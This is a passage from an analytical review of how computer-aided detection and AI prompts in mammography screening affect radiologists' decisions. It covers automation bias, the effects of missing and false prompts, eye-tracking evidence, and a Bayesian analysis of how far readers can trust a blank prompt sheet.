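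However, all 19 radiologists also recalled more women overall, and false recalls rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Pooled d′ was 0.50 without prompts and 0.51 with them, so the readers became more willing to recall without getting better at telling cancers from normal cases. The most likely reason for the difference from the British experiments is the number of prompts. This software marked most of the normal cases, so radiologists nearly always had a marked area to worry about. In the British set, 60% of the normal cases had no prompt. Readers may respond to both prompts and their absence, in which case the mix of prompted and unprompted cases would determine whether they recall more women or fewer.

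### Prompts of varied accuracy

Software usually misses cancers that people also find hard to detect, so the best way to isolate the effect of a missing prompt is to change the prompts and keep the films the same. Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, came close to doing this. Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a computer screen. The 85 abnormal cases contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, and the other 35 cases had no abnormalities.

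Each radiologist read the cases in five display modes. One had no prompts. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. By a rough calculation for the 209 images, nearly half of the prompts were correct in the most accurate mode and about one in ten in the least accurate.

The most accurate prompts significantly improved the radiologists' performance over reading without prompts, but performance fell as the prompts became less accurate. False prompts harmed the detection of masses more, while missing prompts harmed the detection of microcalcifications more. Zheng measured overall performance with receiver operating characteristic analysis, which compares readers across all possible thresholds, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to radiologists becoming more or less strict.

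With less accurate prompts, the radiologists also missed significantly more abnormalities in areas without a prompt, and all seven showed the same trends. This supports the British result, since the readers and the images stayed the same and only the software's output changed. It also suggests that with more accurate software, readers could miss fewer of the abnormalities it fails to mark.

Zheng's worst mode was much worse than the commercial software of the time. It placed two false prompts per image, or eight for a woman with four images, while the ImageChecker placed about two per case, close to the lower of Zheng's two rates. The ImageChecker's sensitivity in the UK trial was 75%, between the two values that Zheng tested. The trial's unchanged average is therefore consistent with Zheng's finding that very accurate prompts help and poor ones do harm.

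In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) used the same numbers of cases and abnormalities and the same five modes, but with a single reader, who ignored every prompted area and reported only abnormalities elsewhere. This reader found 76% of the abnormalities without prompts on the screen, but only 43–60% of the unprompted abnormalities when prompts were shown.

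The comparison with 76% probably overstates the harm done by the prompts, because that figure covers all the abnormalities and the unprompted ones may have been fainter than average. The effect of false prompts is easier to interpret. When their number rose from 0.5 to 2 per image, the reader found significantly fewer of the unprompted abnormalities, even though the extra prompts gave no information about them. If the same abnormalities lacked prompts at both rates, their faintness cannot explain the drop.

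This kind of harm can occur even when a reader does not trust the software. The reader deliberately ignored every marked area, so false prompts may have distracted them from the rest of the image or made it harder to search. One person's results cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a reader could miss a cancer when the screen has many prompts as well as when it has none.

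## Does wrong advice from present AI systems mislead readers too?

Wrong advice from present AI systems probably misleads readers, but the most striking figure may overstate the effect. In an experiment published in 2026, readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The same readers recalled fewer healthy women when they had AI, and they always used it on their second reading of the films. The AI's misses may therefore explain only part of the fall in sensitivity.

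### Ten NHS readers and 14 missed cancers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then interpreted the same cases six weeks later with Lunit's system, which marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

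The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would be wrong in nearly half of them. It correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It also wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Unaided | Aided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 missed cancers: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% | −32 points |
| 14 marked normal cases: median specificity | 21% | 39% | +18 points |

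Of the 14 women whose cancers the AI had missed, the median reader recalled 10 without AI and between five and six with it.

Sensitivity must have fallen in all ten readers, not just a few unusual ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper in *Radiology*, gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on how many readers changed in each direction and by how much. If AI had no effect, each reader would be as likely to go up as down, and the chance of all ten moving the same way would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. That is the smallest p-value the test can give for ten readers, and it requires all ten to move the same way.

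The test accounts for differences between readers but not between films, and 14 cancers is a small sample. However, these readers could find most of the 14, recalling 71% of them when unaided. In the British experiments of 2004, unaided readers recalled only 46% of the unmarked cancers, which made it hard to tell whether a reader who missed a cancer had been misled or could not see the tumour. Regression toward the mean is also unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers grouped the cases by the AI's output, not by how readers did in the first round.

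### Misled, or only stricter?

Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and both changes mean fewer recalls. Readers who had simply become stricter would produce the same pattern.

The bell-curve calculation used for the 2004 experiments gives a rough estimate of how much strictness could explain. A rise in specificity from 21% to 39% corresponds to a threshold shift of about half a standard deviation, which would lower sensitivity for the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. Strictness could therefore account for about 20 points of the 32-point drop. The other 12 fit better with readers being misled by the AI's misses. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from the medians of ten readers and assume that the threshold shifted equally for every kind of case.

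Taib and colleagues always put the aided reading second, unlike Taylor and colleagues in the UK trial, so the order of the readings, rather than AI, could have caused any shift. For example, after going through 60 unusually suspicious cases, readers might have become less likely to judge a case suspicious.

The best check would be the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, as the marked cancers were in Taplin's study of older CAD. A similar fall in sensitivity on those would suggest that readers had become stricter in general, but the conference abstract gives no sensitivity for them.

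The AI's scores could also have made readers stricter about what they recalled. AuntMinnie describes a normal case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Under the study's rule, the AI had raised a false alarm that the readers sensibly dismissed. But a reader might well find a score of 35% reassuring. An earlier Swedish study of the same product set the threshold for a suspicious case at 40, and by that standard the AI's advice here was correct.

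One case can't show how often this happened, but it weakens the researchers' inference that "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions", which they use to argue that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers. If low scores helped readers dismiss the marks, readers may be less likely to dismiss false marks with high scores.

### A Swedish study of the same system

The Swedish study shows that AI can make readers miss more cancers while improving their judgement overall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the work of reading every case twice and discussing any case flagged in either reading. They did this first without AI, then with it six weeks later.

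| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The first three rows show decisions after discussion, and the last shows which cases the AI flagged. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it and recalled 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one rose from 0.48 to 0.61, so the radiologists became better at telling cancers from normal cases, not just stricter about whom they recalled.

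The AI influenced the radiologists almost entirely by leading them to drop recalls. In their individual readings, they dropped 168 earlier flags after seeing the AI's output and added only six. Of the 168 women, 111 were healthy and 57 had cancer. Nearly all of these changes involved cases that the radiologists had rated 3 on a suspicion scale of 1 to 5, so a low AI score seems to have mattered most when the reader was already in doubt. The radiologists were also more willing to drop a flag for an asymmetry or a distortion of normal tissue than for microcalcifications.

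Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had gradually noticed how many of the women had cancer and begun to recall more of them, and that the AI, with a threshold set for ordinary screening, then led them to recall fewer. Something similar could have happened in the British experiment, where two-thirds of the women had cancer and the median unaided reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whose films the AI had marked. In ordinary screening, readers recall only a few women in every hundred, so an AI system would have far fewer excess recalls to correct, and the loss of sensitivity might also be smaller.

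In the Swedish study, the aided reading also came second, so repetition may have affected the results. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13, which might be due to AI, practice or both.

An AI system can help readers on average and still cause a large loss on the cancers it misses. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the British experiment with the American deployment in which general radiologists began to detect nearly as many cancers as specialists. He calls them findings in "opposite directions" and thinks the human reader explains the difference. But the British figure covers only cancers that the AI missed, while the American one covers every case at the clinics. If an AI system misses one cancer in ten, a gain of 3.6 points on the cancers it catches cancels out a loss of 32 points on those it misses.

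### What the eye-tracking shows

The eye-tracking showed real but very small changes in readers' fixations, the pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14. In a second comparison, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

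Published accounts disagree about which cases had the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie says it was the missed cancers, and Pesapane also says readers spent less time looking at cases that contained cancer. The conference abstract says it was the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked. The abstract is almost certainly right, because Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. Hall prints the two durations as 54 and 56 seconds, which must be a slip. For missed cancers, the evidence is that readers made slightly fewer fixations, not shorter ones.

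The eye-tracking evidence is too weak to support Pesapane's claim that it "explained the mechanism" behind the missed cancers. A 6% drop in fixations could hardly explain the loss of nearly half of readers' recalls unless the missing fixations were the ones that would have landed on the tumour. An average fixation rate for the whole case can't show whether they were, because it doesn't distinguish a reader who looked straight at the cancer and decided against recall from one who never looked there.

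The eye-tracking is more useful for judging whether repetition explains the change in how readers searched. According to the researchers' statement in Hall's article, fixations changed only where the AI was wrong. If readers had searched less simply because they had seen the films before, they should have done so on all of them. The difference gives some support to the view that the AI's errors affected how readers looked, but only limited support, because a change that went undetected in one group of cases could be as large as one detected in another.

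Readers also took longer on cases with many marks. AuntMinnie reports a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Marks take time to check, but cases with four or more may also be more complicated, and readers might have spent longer on them anyway.

### Advice that researchers made wrong on purpose

Researchers can also invent the advice, which lets them choose the cases on which it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which radiologists use to describe findings and decide what should happen next. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system.

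The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

| Radiologists | Correct category, suggestion right | Correct category, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
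| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls of 37 to 60 points are not comparable with the 32 points in the British experiment, because a radiologist who chose the wrong category did not necessarily miss a cancer. Two neighbouring categories may differ only in how soon the woman should have another examination.

The abstract doesn't mention anyone reading the same mammograms without suggestions. Each row of the table therefore compares different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions could have been harder. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the study with strong internal validity because it compared each reader with themselves, but that doesn't control for differences between mammograms. Without an unaided reading, nobody can tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused, or whether the correct suggestions helped.

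Difficulty is still unlikely to explain the inexperienced radiologists' entire fall from 80% to 20%, because the 12 films would have to be extraordinarily hard. The direction of the errors also suggests that the advice contributed. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists leaned toward it more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

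In a later simulation, reported in Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues' *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heat map showing which areas had influenced it. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong in some cases. With AI but no heat map, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of their decisions on those cases and anchoring bias, which means staying too close to the first opinion they saw, in 33.9%.

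Both rates were about half as high with heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports automation bias with heat maps in 32 of 180 decisions, which implies that each of the six radiologists received wrong advice on 30 cases. The 36.1% rate is therefore 65 of 180 decisions. Where the researchers had not tampered with the advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heat maps. Readers who evidently could benefit from good advice therefore also followed bad advice in about a third of cases.

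### Do readers defer more to AI than to a colleague?

A wrong opinion from another person might mislead readers just as much. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with cases from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists read each case first, and four other radiologists were the second readers. They could accept the first reader's marks, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly chose whether the first opinion came from AI or a person and, separately, whether to tell the second reader which.

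The odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI than when it came from a radiologist. On this evidence, radiologists do not trust AI more than they trust a colleague. However, the two kinds of first reader may have made different mistakes. The AI's specificity was 79.5%, against 84.5% for the radiologists, and its extra false positives may have been easy to reject. The second readers also knew their job was to check someone else's work, and a person using AI as an aid may feel less strongly that checking is their job.

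Readers in a real screening service also rejected most of the AI's false alarms. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI sent 1,345 cases for additional human review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 96% of the AI's flags. They dismissed more than half of these after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the radiologists in the Swedish experiment did not have. But a flag gives readers something to examine and reject, and these figures don't show how readers behave when the AI fails to flag a cancer.

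### Does experience protect readers?

In the mammography experiments, experience weakened the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues still chose the wrong category more than half the time. In the simulation, the most experienced readers showed automation bias in 30.0% of decisions with wrong advice, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced.

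A study of brain scans found complete protection, but only against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) with and without AI. The table covers scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Measure | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
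|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: correct category despite a wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Mammograms: automation bias when advice was wrong (Pesapane and colleagues) | 41.7% | about 37% | 30.0% |
| Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans: rated unremarkable despite a false AI mark | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

All three studies found effects in the same direction, but each had few experienced readers, with the largest group being the five in the table's first row. The simulation's percentages fit 25 and 18 of 60 decisions, which implies two radiologists at each of three experience levels. The table's middle figure is derived from these counts by subtraction. A difference of seven decisions in 60 could easily be chance (p about 0.18), even before allowing for there being only two people at each level.

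Another weakness of the first row is that it has no unaided comparison, so the very experienced radiologists' 45.5% could reflect greater skill on difficult films as well as greater resistance to advice. The groups scored almost equally when the suggestions were right, but correct suggestions could have hidden a difference in skill. The brain-scan study is more convincing on this point because its three groups began at nearly the same level and their performance diverged only when they saw the AI's marks.

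Experience may protect against a false mark better than against a missing one. Dratsch and colleagues reported a clear difference between the groups for suggestions that were too high, and the brain-scan comparison also concerns false alarms. The ten British readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet each recalled fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on that study, also noted this contrast, according to Hall. The readers had little experience of AI, which the researchers list as a limitation, and may not yet have learned where the system tends to fail.

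The Swedish study adds little on reader experience because its accounts of who was more experienced appear to conflict. The radiologist in one of its two reading positions dropped 41% of her flags after seeing the AI's output, while 21% were dropped in the other position. A note in the paper describes her as the more experienced, but the methods section gives her more than five years in breast imaging and the other two radiologists more than ten.

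### Why the best readers could still lose most

These results seem to conflict with Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that, on hard cancers, prompts worsened the performance of the six strongest readers in the UK trial the most. This is partly because they ranked readers by accuracy rather than experience.

Even if the same people were both experienced and accurate, they could resist bad advice better and still lose more from it. Wrong advice can cost a reader a cancer only if that reader would otherwise have recalled the woman:

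loss = share recalled unaided × chance that wrong advice reverses the recall

In this invented example, wrong advice reverses 40% of an inexperienced reader's correct recalls but only 20% of an experienced reader's.

| | Recalled unaided | Recalls reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers, inexperienced reader | 80% | 40% | 32 points |
| Easy cancers, experienced reader | 90% | 20% | 18 points |
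| Hard cancers, inexperienced reader | 10% | 40% | 4 points |
| Hard cancers, experienced reader | 50% | 20% | 10 points |

Wrong advice reduces an experienced reader's detection of easy cancers less than an inexperienced reader's, but it reduces detection of hard cancers more, because the inexperienced reader would have missed most of those anyway.

In the UK trial, the two groups' unaided sensitivities on the harder cancers were closer than this, at 40.4% for the six strong readers and 29.3% for the others. If their chances of a reversal equalled the simulation's rates of automation bias, 30.0% and 41.7% respectively, both groups would lose about 12 points. In the trial, the six lost 14.5 points and the others showed no significant loss. Readers who are more resistant to advice can therefore, in principle, still lose more on hard cancers, but a gap that wide would need some further cause,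 such as regression toward the mean, which may have inflated the strong readers' loss.

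## Why would a missing prompt lead a reader to miss a cancer?

The evidence suggests that readers sometimes miss an unprompted cancer because they never look at it, and sometimes because they look at it but judge it harmless. Neither mistake has to be careless, because the absence of a prompt is usually good evidence that a woman does not have cancer.

### Four mechanisms

In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues discuss explanations that fall into four groups. Readers may search less thoroughly because they expect the software to find abnormalities. They may notice a doubtful sign and take the lack of a prompt as reassurance. They may require stronger evidence for recall in every case. Or prompts elsewhere on the films may take up their time and attention.

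Each of these should leave different traces.

| Mechanism | Gaze on the missed cancer | Recall of normal cases | Reader's marks on the films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced search | Brief or none | Falls where there is no prompt | Cancer not marked |
| Reinterpretation | As long as in unaided reading | Falls where there is no prompt | Cancer marked, with low suspicion |
| Stricter threshold | As long as in unaided reading | Falls for all cases | Cancer marked, but woman not recalled |
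| Distraction | Brief, with long looks at the prompts | Same or higher where there are prompts | Prompted areas marked instead |

A fall in recalls of normal cases can show that readers are applying a stricter threshold, but not whether they are searching less or interpreting what they see differently. Readers who search less also notice fewer harmless shadows, so false recalls fall either way. Eye tracking is a better test. Researchers usually sort missed cancers into those the reader never looked at, those the reader looked at for less than about half a second, and those the reader looked at for longer but still dismissed. Even without a computer aid, roughly half of missed cancers fall into the last group, so a missing prompt could influence how readers judge many doubtful signs.

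Distraction by prompts can't explain a miss when the prompt sheet is blank. In the 2004 experiments, the gap between aided and unaided readers was widest for cancers with a blank sheet, so distraction was probably not the main cause in those experiments. It could still matter when prompts are in the wrong place.

### Where readers look

The clearest eye-tracking evidence from experienced readers comes from a Dutch study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, published in July 2025. Twelve breast screening radiologists with a median of 12 years' experience read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both unaided and with an AI system called Transpara. The system put each examination in a risk category and scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100.

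| | Unaided | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

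The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal case. It rose significantly, so the radiologists got better at telling cancers from normal cases. They took about as long as before but spent more of that time on the cancers and looked at about a seventh less of the breast.

This narrowing of attention helps when the AI marks the cancer, because the reader examines it for longer. If the AI fails to mark the cancer, the reader pays less attention to the area that contains it. Readers cannot limit the habit to cases the AI has marked correctly, because they do not know which cases those are.

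The loss from narrower search may be modest. Suppose an unaided reader would look directly at 80 of 100 unmarked cancers. If that number fell in proportion to the area the reader's gaze covered, the reader would look at about 69. The drop could be smaller, since a suspicious area can attract the eye from a distance. Even without AI, the radiologists' gaze covered only a ninth of the breast, yet they recalled more than 80% of the cancers.

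Gommers and colleagues averaged their results over all 75 cancers, so these figures don't show what happened to the ones the AI missed. According to *Sharper Screening* (2025), a summary of the study, rates of the different kinds of error did not change significantly. But readers missed cancers in only 165 of 900 unaided readings and 115 of 900 aided ones, so a moderate shift from one kind of error to another could easily have gone unnoticed.

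The radiologists did not find the cancers faster with AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the researchers as suggesting that readers began with their usual search while also considering the risk category. If so, the AI may have helped mostly by making readers examine a suspicious area for longer, and less by showing them something they would have overlooked.

A low risk category is a more explicit sign than a blank prompt sheet that the computer found nothing suspicious. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores "likely reassured radiologists" and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. She accepts that relying on wrong advice could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk fairly low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. The AI's accuracy affects how often its advice is wrong, but doesn't make a reader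 any more likely to catch a cancer that the AI has missed.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found a similar narrowing in an eye-tracking experiment in 2012. Volunteers without radiology training searched for a letter T among Ls, some with a simulated CAD system marking possible targets. Those with the marks looked at less of the display. They also missed unmarked targets more often than volunteers who had no marks. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) compare this result with their own in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*.

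Readers therefore do search less, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because Taib and colleagues measured only a small drop in fixations.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30% when 1% of the images did.

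There are two main explanations. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. They may also require stronger evidence before reporting a target. Eye-tracking supports early stopping, since people in one study had not looked at most of the targets they missed. Other experiments found that rarity changed people's threshold for reporting a target but not their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′).

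The size of this effect in medical readers is less certain. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cancer cases to a breast screening service's ordinary work over six months, and readers missed more of them there than when cancers were common. In 2003, Gur and colleagues found that changing the frequency of abnormalities such as lung nodules and rib fractures made little difference to the area under the ROC curve. But that area stays the same when readers only start to need stronger evidence before reporting an abnormality, so the two results may not conflict.

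Kunar and colleagues studied the effects of cancer's rarity and computer prompts together. They ran five experiments, each with 24 volunteers who were not mammogram readers and were mostly in their twenties. The researchers pasted a tumour into real mammograms and used a red box as the prompt. In the first two experiments, the volunteers looked for one particular cancer.

| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
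|---|---|---|
| No computer aid (experiment 1) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Aid, box on the cancer (experiment 2) | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Aid, box elsewhere (experiment 2) | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid, no box (experiment 2) | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, volunteers with the aid missed a quarter of the cancers it didn't box. Volunteers who never had an aid missed a tenth, which was significantly fewer. When cancers were common, volunteers rarely missed one, whether or not it had a box.

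Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to overreliance on the prompts, but the prevalence effect could explain them just as well. In the 2% condition, only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer (about one in 190), compared with 80 of the 1,250 images with a box (one in 16). Volunteers who saw no box therefore had reason to think a cancer was even less likely than usual. In the 50% condition, about a fifth of the images without a box contained a cancer, and volunteers kept finding them.

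Response times are consistent with readers ending their search early when there is no prompt. When cancers were rare, volunteers with the aid spent an average of 0.67 seconds on a cancer-free image without a box, compared with 0.93 seconds for volunteers without the aid. However, those with the aid saw five times as many images in that condition, so practice may have made them faster.

The results changed in the fourth experiment, a harder task in which volunteers looked for four kinds of cancer and four kinds of benign mass. When cancers were rare, they missed 3.0% of cancers with a box in the right place, 24.4% with a box elsewhere and 16.3% with no box. A separate group without any aid missed 20.0%. A missing box therefore did no visible harm, but a misplaced one may have, as we would expect if it distracted them. Volunteers with the aid also reported a mass in 47% of cancer-free images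 with a box and 32% of those without one, compared with 13% in the unaided group. Because they were more willing to report a mass, the results could have hidden some harm from missing boxes.

The rarity of cancer also made no difference to how often the volunteers missed it in that experiment, so it is unclear whether enriched test sets, in which cancers are common, make missing prompts seem less harmful than they are in routine screening. The second experiment suggests that such test sets could have this effect, but the fourth does not. Neither experiment closely resembles a radiologist's work, because the volunteers answered within a second or two and no patient depended on their answers.

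### Signs that readers see and dismiss

Researchers have watched readers reinterpret prompts. Hartswood saw readers use prompts for more than detection while trying out PROMAM, a system built by the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh and the University of Edinburgh. These readers often had trouble understanding its prompts.

Alberdi and colleagues report that some readers observed using the ImageChecker treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. A more thorough search would not help in such a case, because the reader has already found a possible sign of cancer and the missing prompt has changed how they judge it.

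These observations show that some readers reason this way, but not how often they do so or how many cancers they miss as a result. The observations may also understate the problem, because an observer can only record reasoning that a reader voices or shows. Alberdi and colleagues point out that much of an expert's skill is not explicit, so readers may adapt to the software without realising it, in which case warning them not to be swayed by a missing prompt would do little good.

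Colleagues can influence readers in a similar way. Hartswood found that in ordinary clinic work, seeing how a colleague reached a decision can give the next reader useful evidence but can also bias them.

The marks that readers made in the UK trial are harder to interpret. For cancerous areas without a correct prompt, the share that readers marked fell at least as much as the share they judged suspicious. If readers had noticed these areas as often as before but found them less suspicious, the share marked should have stayed about the same. This is some evidence that readers searched less. But they were marking areas they found suspicious, so they may not have marked an area they had looked at and dismissed.

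Kunar and colleagues asked volunteers who reported a mass whether it was cancerous or benign, which separated finding a cancer from recognizing it. In the fourth experiment, volunteers correctly identified 74% of the cancers they found when there was no box, but only 60% when there was a box somewhere else, and called the rest benign. The researchers suggest that volunteers assumed any cancer would have a box on it, so they judged a mass outside the box to be benign. In this experiment, identification was no worse with no box than with a correctly placed one, so the result is evidence about misplaced prompts, not about mammograms with no prompts.

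### Changes before the prompts appear

Readers are supposed to form an opinion before they see any prompts and never to drop a recall because a prompt is missing. Alberdi and colleagues describe how a reader could obey both rules and still miss a cancer because of the software:

1. The reader notices a doubtful shadow. Reading alone, they would recall the woman to be safe.
2. Because they know that prompts will follow, they provisionally decide against recall.
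3. No prompt appears on the shadow, so they have no reason to change the decision.

The reader has not reversed a decision, so a record of decisions before and after the prompts would show no harm. The software affected the decision only because the reader expected its help. Alberdi and colleagues think preventing this with instructions may be very difficult, or even impossible.

Readers may also search a mammogram less thoroughly the first time because they know they will look again with prompts. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*

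Either effect would distort studies that use the first look as their unaided baseline, as the Korean AI-STREAM study did. If readers are less careful or stricter because they know AI output is coming, the baseline will be too low and the AI will seem to help more than it does. The UK trial avoided this by having readers do the unaided reading in a separate session, with no prompts to come.

### When relying on a blank sheet is reasonable

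Bayes' theorem gives the chance of cancer after a reader learns whether there are any prompts. Suppose that 0.8% of women have cancer, and that the software leaves 7.5% of cancers and 27% of normal cases without any prompt. These rates are within the range of the case sets in the UK trial. Then:

P(cancer | no prompt) = (0.008 × 0.075) / (0.008 × 0.075 + 0.992 × 0.27) = 0.22%

P(cancer | prompt) = (0.008 × 0.925) / (0.008 × 0.925 + 0.992 × 0.73) = 1.01%

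The same calculation for 10,000 women gives these numbers:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 6 | 2,678 | 0.22% |
| At least one prompt | 74 | 7,242 | 1.01% |
| All women | 80 | 9,920 | 0.80% |

A prompt barely changes the probability of cancer, because most normal cases have at least one too. The absence of any prompts lowers that probability to little more than a quarter of what it was. Alberdi and colleagues also argue that when most prompts are false, their absence can be more informative than their presence.

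This matters most when the reader is in doubt. Suppose a reader has found an ambiguous shadow, thinks there is a 5% chance of cancer, and recalls anyone whose chance is above 3%. A blank sheet divides the odds of cancer by 3.6 (27 / 7.5), which lowers the chance to 1.4%. A prompt multiplies the odds by about 1.27 (92.5 / 73), which raises the chance to 6.3%. The reader would recall the woman after seeing a prompt or with no computer advice at all, but not after seeing a blank sheet.

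For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues warn that telling readers to ignore missing prompts could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that following the advice would make their decisions worse than they could be. A reader who ignores good evidence will recall more healthy women or, if they compensate with a stricter threshold for recall, miss other cancers.

This reasoning is flawed for an ambiguous shadow, because the 7.5% is an average over all cancers and the software tends to miss the same ones that readers find hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software gives no prompt for 30% of faint cancers and for 25% of healthy women with similar-looking shadows. A missing prompt would then raise the reader's estimate of the chance of cancer slightly, from 5% to 5.9%, so it would offer no reassurance in the cases where the reader most wants it. Whether readers should rely on a missing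 prompt therefore depends on how often the software misses doubtful cancers, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

Experience is unlikely to teach readers the difference. They see false prompts on the screen, but a reader who dismisses an unprompted cancer may learn of it only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for screening, up to three years later. Alberdi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's trust in a tool fell sharply once they noticed its errors. Because readers constantly notice false prompts and rarely notice missing ones, they can easily learn to distrust prompts but trust a sheet that has none. The misses they do notice are mostly cancers they can recognise without the software.

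The prompts were less reliable in the 2004 test set, where a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Half of all the cases in the set were cancers, so a lack of prompts was still evidence against cancer, but much weaker evidence than readers with such a habit had reason to expect.

### Is "bias" the right word?

Whether the readers in the 2004 experiments showed automation bias depends on how we define it. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues apply the term to situations where people make more errors with a computer aid than without it. By that definition the readers were biased, however sensible their reasoning was. If bias means giving advice more weight than it deserves, a missed cancer alone doesn't prove it, because a reader who uses good evidence correctly will still sometimes be wrong.

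Skitka's flight experiment is an easier case than mammogram reading because the students had gauges they knew they could trust. Mammogram readers have only an uncertain image and an uncertain tool, and combining the two is not in itself a mistake.

Alberdi and colleagues cite Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise machines, as objecting that the related term "complacency" blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool. His objection seems right for a reader who relies on a blank sheet only as much as its record over thousands of cases justifies. The designers chose how many false prompts to allow and which cancers to target, and those choices largely determine how strongly a blank sheet indicates that there is no cancer.

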